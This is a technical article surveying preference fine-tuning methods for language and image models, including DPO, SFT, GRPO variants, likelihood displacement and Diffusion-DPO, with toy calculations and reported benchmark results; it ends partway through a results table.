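$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

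The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the toy case, each response has one adjustable score. If the model writes A and training rejects it, A's score falls by 0.4. If the model writes B or C and training rejects that, A's score rises by 0.6. The model writes A 60% of the time and B or C 40% of the time, so the two effects cancel on average.

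Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on pairs of this kind. Swamy and colleagues proved, without any assumptions about the model, that if SPIN's loss is linear, as in the calculation above, its average gradient equals that of SFT.

Pan and colleagues proved that DPO comes close to SFT in the same set-up, but doesn't match it exactly because DPO gives each pair a weight that depends on the rejected response. If all the weights were 0.5, as they are at the start, the rejected responses would cancel. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls slowly as the gap in log-ratios grows, and is still 0.40 at a gap of 4. At a gap of 20, which long responses can reach, the weight is 0.12 and the cancellation is much less complete.

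The model's old attempts do not cancel out either. Suppose the rejected responses all come from the base model, which writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the preferred ones follow the distribution 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ then ends at 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24, well past the preferred distribution. The old attempts mark where the model started, and DPO continues in the direction from there to the preferred responses. That helps in this toy case, but DPO would exaggerate an irrelevant habit in the preferred responses in the same way.

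### Methods that need only good examples

Some researchers have looked for other ways to use the model's own samples when nobody has labelled any response as bad. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, start from the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The right and wrong answers share every word up to the last number. SFT makes the right ending more likely, but the wrong one may stay likely as well. Their loss adds a second term to SFT:

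$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \tau\log\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

The sum runs over every possible response, and $\tau$ is a temperature that the developer chooses. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities sum to one, so the second term is zero and only SFT remains. When $\tau$ is below 1, likely responses make up a larger share of the sum than their probability. At $\tau = 0.5$ the toy probabilities are squared, so A makes up 78% of the sum instead of 60%, and training pushes A down by the difference. (This method is unrelated to dynamic fine-tuning, which is also abbreviated DFT.)

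Training pushes A down because it is common, even though nobody has judged it bad. If the three responses make up 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16 of the preferred responses, the best policy for this loss at $\tau = 0.5$ gives them probabilities of 0.41, 0.36 and 0.24. The result would be the same if A were common because raters liked short answers. The method therefore suits questions with one right answer, where any other likely response is probably a mistake, whereas in open-ended writing the other likely responses may be good.

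Nobody can compute the sum for a real model, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from samples. They prompt the base model to write bad responses, correct for how likely it was to write each one, and keep a running average for every prompt. They report that this method outperforms SFT and matches or outperforms SFT followed by preference training.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward model from good examples. Training raises the reward of each example and lowers the reward of the current policy's response to the same prompt. The policy then trains against the new reward, with a KL penalty, and the cycle repeats. Li, Li and colleagues tested the method on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. On held-out pairs, SFT gave the rejected responses higher probability than the preferred ones, while their methods ranked the two correctly. On a public leaderboard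 of language-model benchmarks, the average rose from 59.47 to 61.03.

The good examples contain the same information as before, so the gain must come from how the method uses it. If the reward could take any value, the best policy would match the examples, as in SFT, but a limit on the reward prevents this. Suppose a base model gives three responses equal probability, the data contain one of them, and the reward divided by $\beta$ must lie between 0 and 2. SFT moves all the probability to that response, but the reward-based policy gives it 79% and leaves about 11% for each of the others. This is useful if the base model's probabilities for the others were well founded.

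### Two attempts and a judge

When the model writes both responses and a rater picks one, the rejected response no longer follows the model's own distribution, because the rater selected against it. Its effect therefore no longer averages to zero.

In the toy case, SFT on the winners at first pushes the scores of A, B and C by −0.13, +0.07 and +0.06 on average. Subtracting the loser's push gives −0.26, +0.14 and +0.12, a step in the same direction and exactly twice as long. This holds for any pair of independent attempts from the current model, since winners and losers together make up the model's own distribution. On average, then, subtracting the loser's push has the same effect on the first step as doubling the learning rate.

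Subtracting the losing response makes the training step less noisy. In 46% of the toy pairs, the two responses are identical. SFT still trains on these pairs, mostly by making "Yes." more likely, which other pairs then have to offset. Identical pairs have no effect on the contrastive step because the two responses cancel out. If both methods take steps of the same average size, the contrastive step has about 40% of the variance of the SFT step.

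Pairs sampled from the current model also change as it improves. Only 6% of the base model's pairs compare B with C. At the RLHF optimum for $\beta = 0.5$, where the model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the share is 35%. A rater who judges these new pairs therefore spends more time on choices the model still gets wrong and less on whether "Yes." is too short.

People can judge the model's new attempts, but most developers save money by having a reward model do it, usually one trained on the old comparisons. The reward model's labels contain no new information about what people want, so it is less obvious why they should help than why new human judgments would.

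### When fresh attempts help

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested two features of training methods separately. The first is on-policy sampling, in which the current model writes new responses during training. The second is training that pushes down the probability of some responses. SFT on the preferred responses has neither feature, DPO on a fixed dataset has only the second, repeated best-of-n tuning has only the first, and PPO has both.

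They built three tests in which length alone determined quality, so they could measure the true reward throughout. They varied how many responses the model wrote before each round of updates. With a larger batch, the responses were more out of date by the later updates.

| Test | Where the best responses lie | Fresher samples | DPO compared with SFT on preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest response wins | Rare under the starting model | Faster and better | DPO much better |
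| Shortest wins, and 95% of the data is cut short | Rare, and the data look unlike the model's own responses | Faster and better, by a wider margin | DPO much better |
| Closest to average length wins | Common under the starting model | Little difference | Little difference |

In the first two tests, DPO on fresh pairs judged by a reward model did better than PPO, repeated SFT, or DPO on fixed data. The third test supports the view that good preferred responses are enough. If the model already writes the best responses often, SFT only has to change it a little. In one very small problem of this kind, with single-token responses, best-of-n tuning beat IPO.

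Tajwar and colleagues then tested more realistic data, starting with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a simulated test of preference learning. Fresher samples gave a higher reward with both a reinforcement-learning method and a supervised one. DPO on fixed data also improved the reward more than SFT on the preferred responses, both on AlpacaFarm and with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaFarm result is unsurprising, because the preferred response was only the better of two attempts by the same small model. The UltraFeedback result is harder to reconcile with the near-tie that Pan and colleagues found, because many of the UltraFeedback responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. However, the two teams used different starting models, and Tajwar and colleagues measured a reward model's score instead of a win rate.

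Their explanation rests on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT has to cover all the preferred responses. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples minimises the divergence in the other direction, which lets it settle on a few good responses and reach them sooner. They prove this for particular cases, such as when two responses are equally likely but one should be much more likely. They also suspect that lowering the probability of some responses makes the training signal less noisy, which fits the calculation above, but they leave the proof to others.

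However, sampling also limits how quickly the model learns good but rare responses. A simple policy-gradient update changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times how far its utility is above the average, so the score of a response that the model never writes doesn't change. The product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for C. C is much better than B, but its score rises no faster because the model writes it less often.

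### The same data, with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues asked why labels from an old reward model help. They first proved that, in an ideal case, such labels shouldn't help. A policy can also serve as a reward model, with the log-probability of a response as its reward. Suppose the reward models a developer can train are exactly those that correspond to some policy. Then fitting a reward model to the comparisons and finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting a policy to the comparisons directly, because both methods search the same options and score them by the same likelihood. With a reference model and a few more assumptions, RLHF and DPO also give the same result.

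Earlier arguments for this equivalence assumed plenty of data and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model. This argument needs neither assumption, because if either failed, both methods would make the same mistakes. It does assume that training finds the exact optimum.

The prediction was then tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The first method used DPO to train a policy on about 93,000 human comparisons. The second used the same comparisons to train a reward model from the same starting model. A policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the results of both methods.

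The second method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher when the comparison was repeated with different amounts of data. Both methods took the same number of training steps, so training length does not explain the difference. A further round with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the human data, without any new human judgments. The policies generated all their summaries in one batch before training, so a developer can get much of the benefit without sampling continuously.

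Swamy and colleagues went through five possible explanations:

- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But a reward model trained on the old data labelled them, so they add no information.
- Fixed-data methods might fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. But both methods used the same regularisation, and the gap remained.
- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier. But adding prompts, for nearly three times as much data, hardly changed the win rate.
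- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But even when all the responses came from one model, a further round with the reward model still improved the policy that DPO had trained. (A single round that started from the SFT model only roughly matched DPO in this test.)
- Reward models might generalise better to new responses. They did, but they were also better on pairs like those in training, and this explanation gives no reason why.

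They do not claim to have ruled these out completely. The first answer is the weakest because it relies on information theory, and training does not use information perfectly. Similarly, a student who works through a proof learns something, even though the theorem already followed from the axioms.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good judge is simpler than a good writer. They compare the task to a maze, where recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. DPO has to learn all the turns from the comparisons, while RLHF learns the simpler rule first, then works out the turns by trying routes and scoring them.

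This does not contradict the theorem. The two searches cover the same options, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If the true reward is simple, the reward model will be close to it after training on a modest amount of data, and the second stage only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did.

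If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the policy wrote summaries of only two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. The extra round with the reward model improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. In the second, a summary scored well if its words matched those of a particular human summary, in order. A judge would have to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The extra round brought no improvement, while a second pass over the fixed data helped slightly.

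The advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the right choice at every turn in the maze. Swamy and colleagues instead found about the same gap at every data size they tried, and they conclude that their dataset was still far too small. That may be true, but they would have seen the same result if the prediction were wrong. The two-word test is more convincing, although it replaced human judgments with GPT-4o's as well as changing the length.

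If the explanation is right, rejected responses may be most useful for training the judge. The policy could then train only on the responses the judge picks, as in repeated best-of-n tuning.

### Wrong attempts at reasoning problems

For maths problems, a program can label each of the model's attempts as right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. Unlike a human preference, this label doesn't show which of two correct solutions a reader would rather have. But it gives new information about every new attempt, whereas a reward model can only apply what it learned from old comparisons.

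GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Wu, Zhou and colleagues included in their maths experiment, uses such labels by comparing attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, although these are the problems on which it most needs to improve.

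Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization*, propose a remedy for that case. When every attempt fails, their method (GCPO) replaces one of them with a correct solution that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote in advance. With 16 attempts, the correct solution gets a weight of +3.87 and each of the 15 remaining failures gets −0.26. On all other problems, training proceeds as usual. They tuned two reasoning models and averaged ten maths benchmarks:

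| Training | 1.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 65.4 |
| SFT | 29.2 | 64.2 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 44.7 | 66.3 |
| LUFFY, which mixes outside solutions into reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| GCPO | 47.6 | 67.0 |

SFT made both models worse. GCPO's lead over DAPO could come from the outside solutions, from contrasting them with the failures, or from both. LUFFY also uses outside solutions but did much worse on the small model, so the solutions alone probably don't explain the whole lead. On the larger model the differences are small.

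Wrong answers do not always help, though. In a maths experiment by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers did no better than SFT on the right answers alone.

The most useful bad attempts may come from a different model. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes a solution and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The score is the token's log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. In *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on solutions written entirely by a weaker model with 0.6 billion, and kept the teacher's scoring unchanged. The student's average score rose from 48.3 with its own attempts to 56.3 in maths, from 27.2 to 31.1 in programming, and from 37.2 to 41.5 in science. These gains are for answers given without long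 reasoning first. With such reasoning, the overall gain was only about two points.

The zero-gradient calculation helps explain this. Most of the scores are negative on average, whichever model writes the solution, because the teacher's predictions differ from those of both small models. A constant negative score has no average effect when applied to the student's own attempts, but when applied to the weaker model's attempts, it makes the student less likely to write like that model. Hwang and colleagues also tried deliberately making the student's own attempts worse, which helped, but less than using a separate weak model.

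## What goes wrong when a model is pushed away from rejected responses?

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Training can therefore move probability from the rejected response to responses that no rater has seen, such as the one with 81 bold sections. The gap can widen even while both responses in the pair become less likely.

### A lower loss with a less likely preferred response

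*Rethinking DPO* uses an example in which the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. All other responses share the remaining 0.5. Training could change these probabilities in many ways, including these two:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Gap in log-ratios | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
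| Outcome 1 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.699 | 4.32 | 0.50 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.62 |

Most developers would want outcome 2, but outcome 1 has the lower loss. Raising the preferred response's probability from 0.4 to 1 adds only 0.92 to the gap. Each tenfold cut in the rejected response's probability adds 2.3, and these cuts can continue without limit.

The loss therefore allows the preferred response to become less likely, but this does not explain why training would cause it. In the toy case, where each response has its own adjustable score, training on a single pair never lowers the preferred response's probability. If B is preferred to A, a DPO step raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount. With a step of 0.1, B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.34, A's falls from 0.60 to 0.56, and C's stays at about 0.10. For a small step $\delta$, the preferred response's log-probability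 changes by $\delta(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)$, which cannot be negative.

Real models use the same parameters for all responses, so a push on one also moves others.

### "No" over "Never"

At each step, a language model turns the prompt and the words so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in its vocabulary also has its own list, called the unembedding. The model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. When training changes the hidden embedding, it changes every token's score.

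Suppose each list has only one number, which is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and fixed offsets give these responses starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden number in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. This raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the scores of "No" and "Never", with "Never" falling twice as fast. After a move of 2, the probabilities are 0.864 for "Yes", 0.135 for "No" and 0.001 for "Never". The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

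Razin, Malladi and colleagues analysed this mechanism in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and called the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They proved that it cannot happen on a single pair of one-token responses if the hidden embedding stays fixed, which agrees with the toy case. If the embedding can move, the fall tends to be larger when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. Subtracting one unembedding from the other removes much of what they share, and what remains may point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

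They tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
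| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a space before the word, so a shift towards them is harmless. The harmful shifts came from pairs whose two responses had similar meanings. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets or the SFT that comes before DPO. But it also occurred in these runs, which used one prompt and one-word responses, and models that had skipped SFT gave similar results.

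### Training a model to refuse

The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response for DPO. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model selected the preferred one.

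Training lowered the refusal rates it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. When both responses in a pair are refusals, pushing down the rejected one also pushes down the preferred one, as with "No" over "Never". Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs with two harmful responses, and this lowered the refusal rate too.

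To predict which pairs cause trouble, they add up the hidden embeddings at every position in each response, giving $H_w$ for the preferred response and $H_l$ for the rejected one. Their similarity score, CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the same multiply-and-add operation as before. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred responses lost more probability the higher the score, and became more likely on the lowest-scoring pairs. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure from earlier work, did not predict the fall.

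Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the rates fell again when more were kept. Human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement, which suggests that the similarity of the responses caused the problem, not the goal of refusing.

Razin and colleagues add that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models. Displacement can even be useful when the preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes, as they sometimes were in Geng and colleagues' experiments, because the model would have to write such responses less often to improve.

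*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that in maths, lost probability is likely to go to wrong responses, because only a few responses to a problem are correct. Displacement also affects models that answer questions about pictures. *ACPO* (2026) found that the implicit reward of the preferred response rose briefly under DPO, then fell steadily. Its method directs most of the pressure at the rejected response and keeps the preferred one's reward fairly stable.

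Some researchers disagree with removing similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but handles them differently in training. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, its method beat two common changes to the loss meant to prevent displacement.

### Adding an SFT term

The most common remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

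$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The extra SFT term always pushes the preferred response up, but its strength, $\alpha$, is hard to choose. At $\alpha = 0.1$, outcome 1 in the numerical example still has a slightly lower loss than outcome 2, 0.62 against 0.63. At $\alpha = 1$, outcome 2 has a much lower loss, 0.73 against 1.70, but the SFT term then pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does at $\beta = 0.1$. In a small experiment in *Rethinking DPO*, this combination drove the preferred responses towards a probability of 1 and moved the model far from its reference.

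A strong SFT term also pulls the model towards preferred responses that are worse than its own. Mao and colleagues note that such terms prevent collapse on maths data, but that models trained with them do poorly on several chat benchmarks. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but removing similar pairs raised the rate further.

DPO-Positive (DPOP) is a more selective remedy that adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty is small unless the likelihood falls a lot. In outcome 1, a penalty strength of 5 raises the loss only from 0.50 to 0.56, still below outcome 2's 0.62.

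### Limiting the push on the rejected response

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) traces DPO's instability to an imbalance between its two gradients. When the loss is differentiated with respect to each response's probability, the gradient for the rejected response is larger by a factor of $\pi_w/\pi_l$. In outcome 1 that factor is 300. They argue that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, DPO mostly suppresses that response and loses control over the preferred one.

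They reproduced this in a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The preferred responses first became more likely, then less likely, and the lost probability went to responses outside the training pairs. The effect was mildest when the model already gave both responses in each pair a fairly high probability, as it would if it had written them itself.

The factor of 300 overstates the imbalance, however, because training changes scores, and DPO pushes the two responses' scores equally hard in opposite directions. The imbalance appears when the same change is measured in probabilities, and it does not by itself make the preferred response less likely. For that to happen, the responses must share parameters, as they do in the small network. Yan and colleagues also mention the words and patterns that the two responses have in common.

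They propose giving the two gradients separate weights that adapt during training, or adding an SFT loss. They report that such changes improved stability and performance, but warn that stronger measures move training further away from preference learning.

*Rethinking DPO* instead limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected response. Its method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

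$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture in the numerical example cannot fall below 0.05, however rare the rejected response becomes. The loss is then 0.67 for outcome 1 and 0.64 for outcome 2, so the better outcome now has the lower loss. If the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. This guarantee is weak, since at $\lambda = 0.5$ the probability could still halve.

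The method had the best scores in the paper's main comparisons, which used Qwen2.5 models:

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The gains over DPO are 1.6 to 2.5 points, and each score comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

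Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, even though a wrong maths solution may contain one bad step and a lot of correct arithmetic. This effect cancels out on the opening words that both responses share, but not on correct steps after the responses diverge. Lowering the probability of those steps can weaken skills needed to produce the preferred response.

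Their method computes a gradient for each token of the rejected response, which shows how the parameters would change to make that token more likely. It compares this gradient with the gradient for the preferred response and with the average gradient over all preferred responses in the dataset. If the token's gradient points the same way as either one, suppressing the token would undo some of what the model learns from preferred responses, so the method gives that token a lower weight.

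They tuned the 7B Olmo 3 model after its SFT stage and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks in maths, reasoning, programming and question answering. The method beat DPO by 0.97 points and the best competing method by 0.65. When they lowered $\beta$, which allows larger changes, DPO got much worse while their method kept improving. The method's formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, whereas DPO's weights are 1, so it also weakens the push on the rejected response as a whole, which may account for part of the gain.

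Other methods also limit the push. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens it according to the pair's current probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term meant to keep the pair's combined probability constant. In outcome 1, that combined probability fell from 0.50 to 0.30.

### What the downward push contributes

Given these problems, a developer might want to train without pushing rejected responses down. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues investigated what the push adds. They split DPO's gradient into its upward and downward parts. They then took the fully trained model's answers to new prompts and, for each version of the model saved earlier in training, calculated whether each part of the gradient would make those answers more or less likely.

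They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from the same dataset, the upward part moved the model towards its final answers, and the downward part had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from HH-RLHF, which the model had not trained on, the upward part led at first while the downward part worked against it, and later the two swapped roles. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar change.

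Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward part may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts. But the final answers are just the ones the model gives after training, so moving towards them is not necessarily an improvement. To test this, they removed each part during the phase in which it opposed the final answers. Win rates fell when they removed the downward part early or the upward part late, so both parts seem useful even when they oppose the model's overall movement. They did not test removing the downward part late in training, when it is supposed to help most with new prompts.

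Pushing a model away from rejected responses may be more useful later in training, after pushing it toward preferred responses has had most of its effect. A modified version of DPO gives some support for this. It starts with more weight on the push toward preferred responses and gradually shifts that weight to the push away from rejected ones. It had higher average win rates than ordinary DPO on all the models tested, with three runs each.

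### Does the tuned model rank responses as raters do?

Models tuned with DPO often give rejected responses a higher probability than preferred ones, even though DPO trains on comparisons. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the tuned models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Llama 2 7B Chat ranked 40% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, or 53% with each log-probability divided by the response's length. These were 7B models that are now old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

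Training also corrected few ranking mistakes. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly had changed order by the time held-out loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Much of this is due to the reference model. Suppose it gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the preferred one, as can easily happen with long responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13. By then, DPO gives the pair little weight. If the difference is 50, the loss must fall below 0.007.

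Even a perfectly trained model may rank some pairs wrongly. At the toy optimum for $\beta = 1$, B is still more likely than C although raters prefer C, even though the implicit rewards are in the right order. A model can therefore learn the raters' order while its probabilities still partly reflect what it tended to write before training. This explains only some of the ranking errors seen in practice. Chen and colleagues estimated that with perfect training, Llama 2 7B Chat would have ranked about 99% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, depending on $\beta$, instead of 40%.

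### Why win rates can tell a different story

A model can rank pairs badly and still write answers that people like. Ranking accuracy measures how often the model gives a dataset's preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, while win rate measures how often the model's own answers beat others. Suppose a tuned model gives an excellent new answer 95% of the time, the dataset's preferred response 1% and the rejected response 2%. It ranks the pair wrongly, but its answers would win most comparisons.

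Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. As the model moved further from the reference model, its ranking accuracy kept improving but its win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling at that point, so a developer who watched only the loss would have trained for too long.

Length biases ranking accuracy downwards and win rate upwards. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −69 and one of 200 tokens has −139. Preferred responses are usually longer than rejected ones, which lowers ranking accuracy. Judges also often favour long answers, which raises the win rate of a model that has learned to write more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a judge treats doubling an answer's length as worth an extra 0.5 in utility, a model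 that doubles the length of its answers without making them more useful wins 62% of comparisons.

Measured results also depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues call human win rates the gold standard, but say they are expensive and depend on who the raters are. Language models are cheaper judges, but many of them miss answers that break the instructions. If similar models label the training pairs and judge the results, the tuned model can score higher by learning the preferences those models share. Tests such as IFEval and GSM8K avoid this because a program checks the answers.

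## Does the same gap appear in image generators?

Researchers directly tested when good preferred examples are enough by tuning a weaker and a stronger image generator on the same human choices. To train on pairs as well, they had to adapt DPO, because nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models. Training starts by mixing an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

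$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises to its maximum, $T$. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$, the mixture is 0.9 times the image plus 0.44 times the noise, and a person could still recognise the image. At 0.01, the noise hides almost all of the image. A neural network receives the mixture, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

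To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise. It then predicts the noise and removes part of it, often repeating this about 50 times. Early steps set the layout, and later ones add details such as lettering.

A language model can produce a given sequence of tokens in only one way, so its probability is a simple product. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless sequences of noisier images, and the image's probability is the total over all of them:

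$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a real model, but there is a usable lower bound. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this bound reduces to the training error. Apart from a constant, the bound on $\log p_\theta(x_0)$ is minus a weighted average of the squared errors in predicting noise added to $x_0$, so it is higher for images the model denoises better.

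SFT on preferred images therefore needs no new method. The developer continues the original training, but only on images that people picked.

### Replacing log-probabilities with denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO in 2023. In place of DPO's log-ratio, it measures how much better the tuned model denoises an image than the reference model does:

$$s_\theta(x_0) = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2$$

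$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x_w)-s_\theta(x_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_w$ is the preferred image, $x_l$ is the rejected one, and $\beta$ includes the weights from the bound. The loss falls when the model denoises the preferred image better than the reference model does, and the rejected image worse.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrace the derivation and its three approximations in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. First, the KL penalty covers the whole sequence of noisy images, which makes it at least as large as a penalty on the finished image alone. Second, training uses one random step at a time instead of all $T$ together. Third, training uses noisy images made by adding ordinary noise to the picture, instead of those the model would actually have passed through to reach it.

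Differences in error are small, so $\beta$ is large, often around 2,000. Suppose the average squared error starts at 0.1000 for both images. If it falls to 0.0995 for the preferred image and rises to 0.1005 for the rejected one, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. But the loss would drop just as far if the errors instead rose to 0.1010 and 0.1020, even though the model would then denoise both images worse. DPO for text has the same problem.

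### The same choices for two base models

Most of these experiments use Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of people's choices between two images. Excluding ties, it has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. The images come mainly from Dreamlike, a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), and from a test version of SDXL, a larger and better model.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, compared publicly released versions of both models, including ones tuned only on the preferred images. Li and colleagues ran SFT on Pick-a-Pic themselves. Both teams scored the results with PickScore and ImageReward, two learned models of human preference. The table shows results on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with PickScore on the same scale for both teams:

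| Base model and source | Score | Before tuning | SFT | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, Xu and colleagues | PickScore | 20.54 | 21.18 | 20.95 |
| | ImageReward | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
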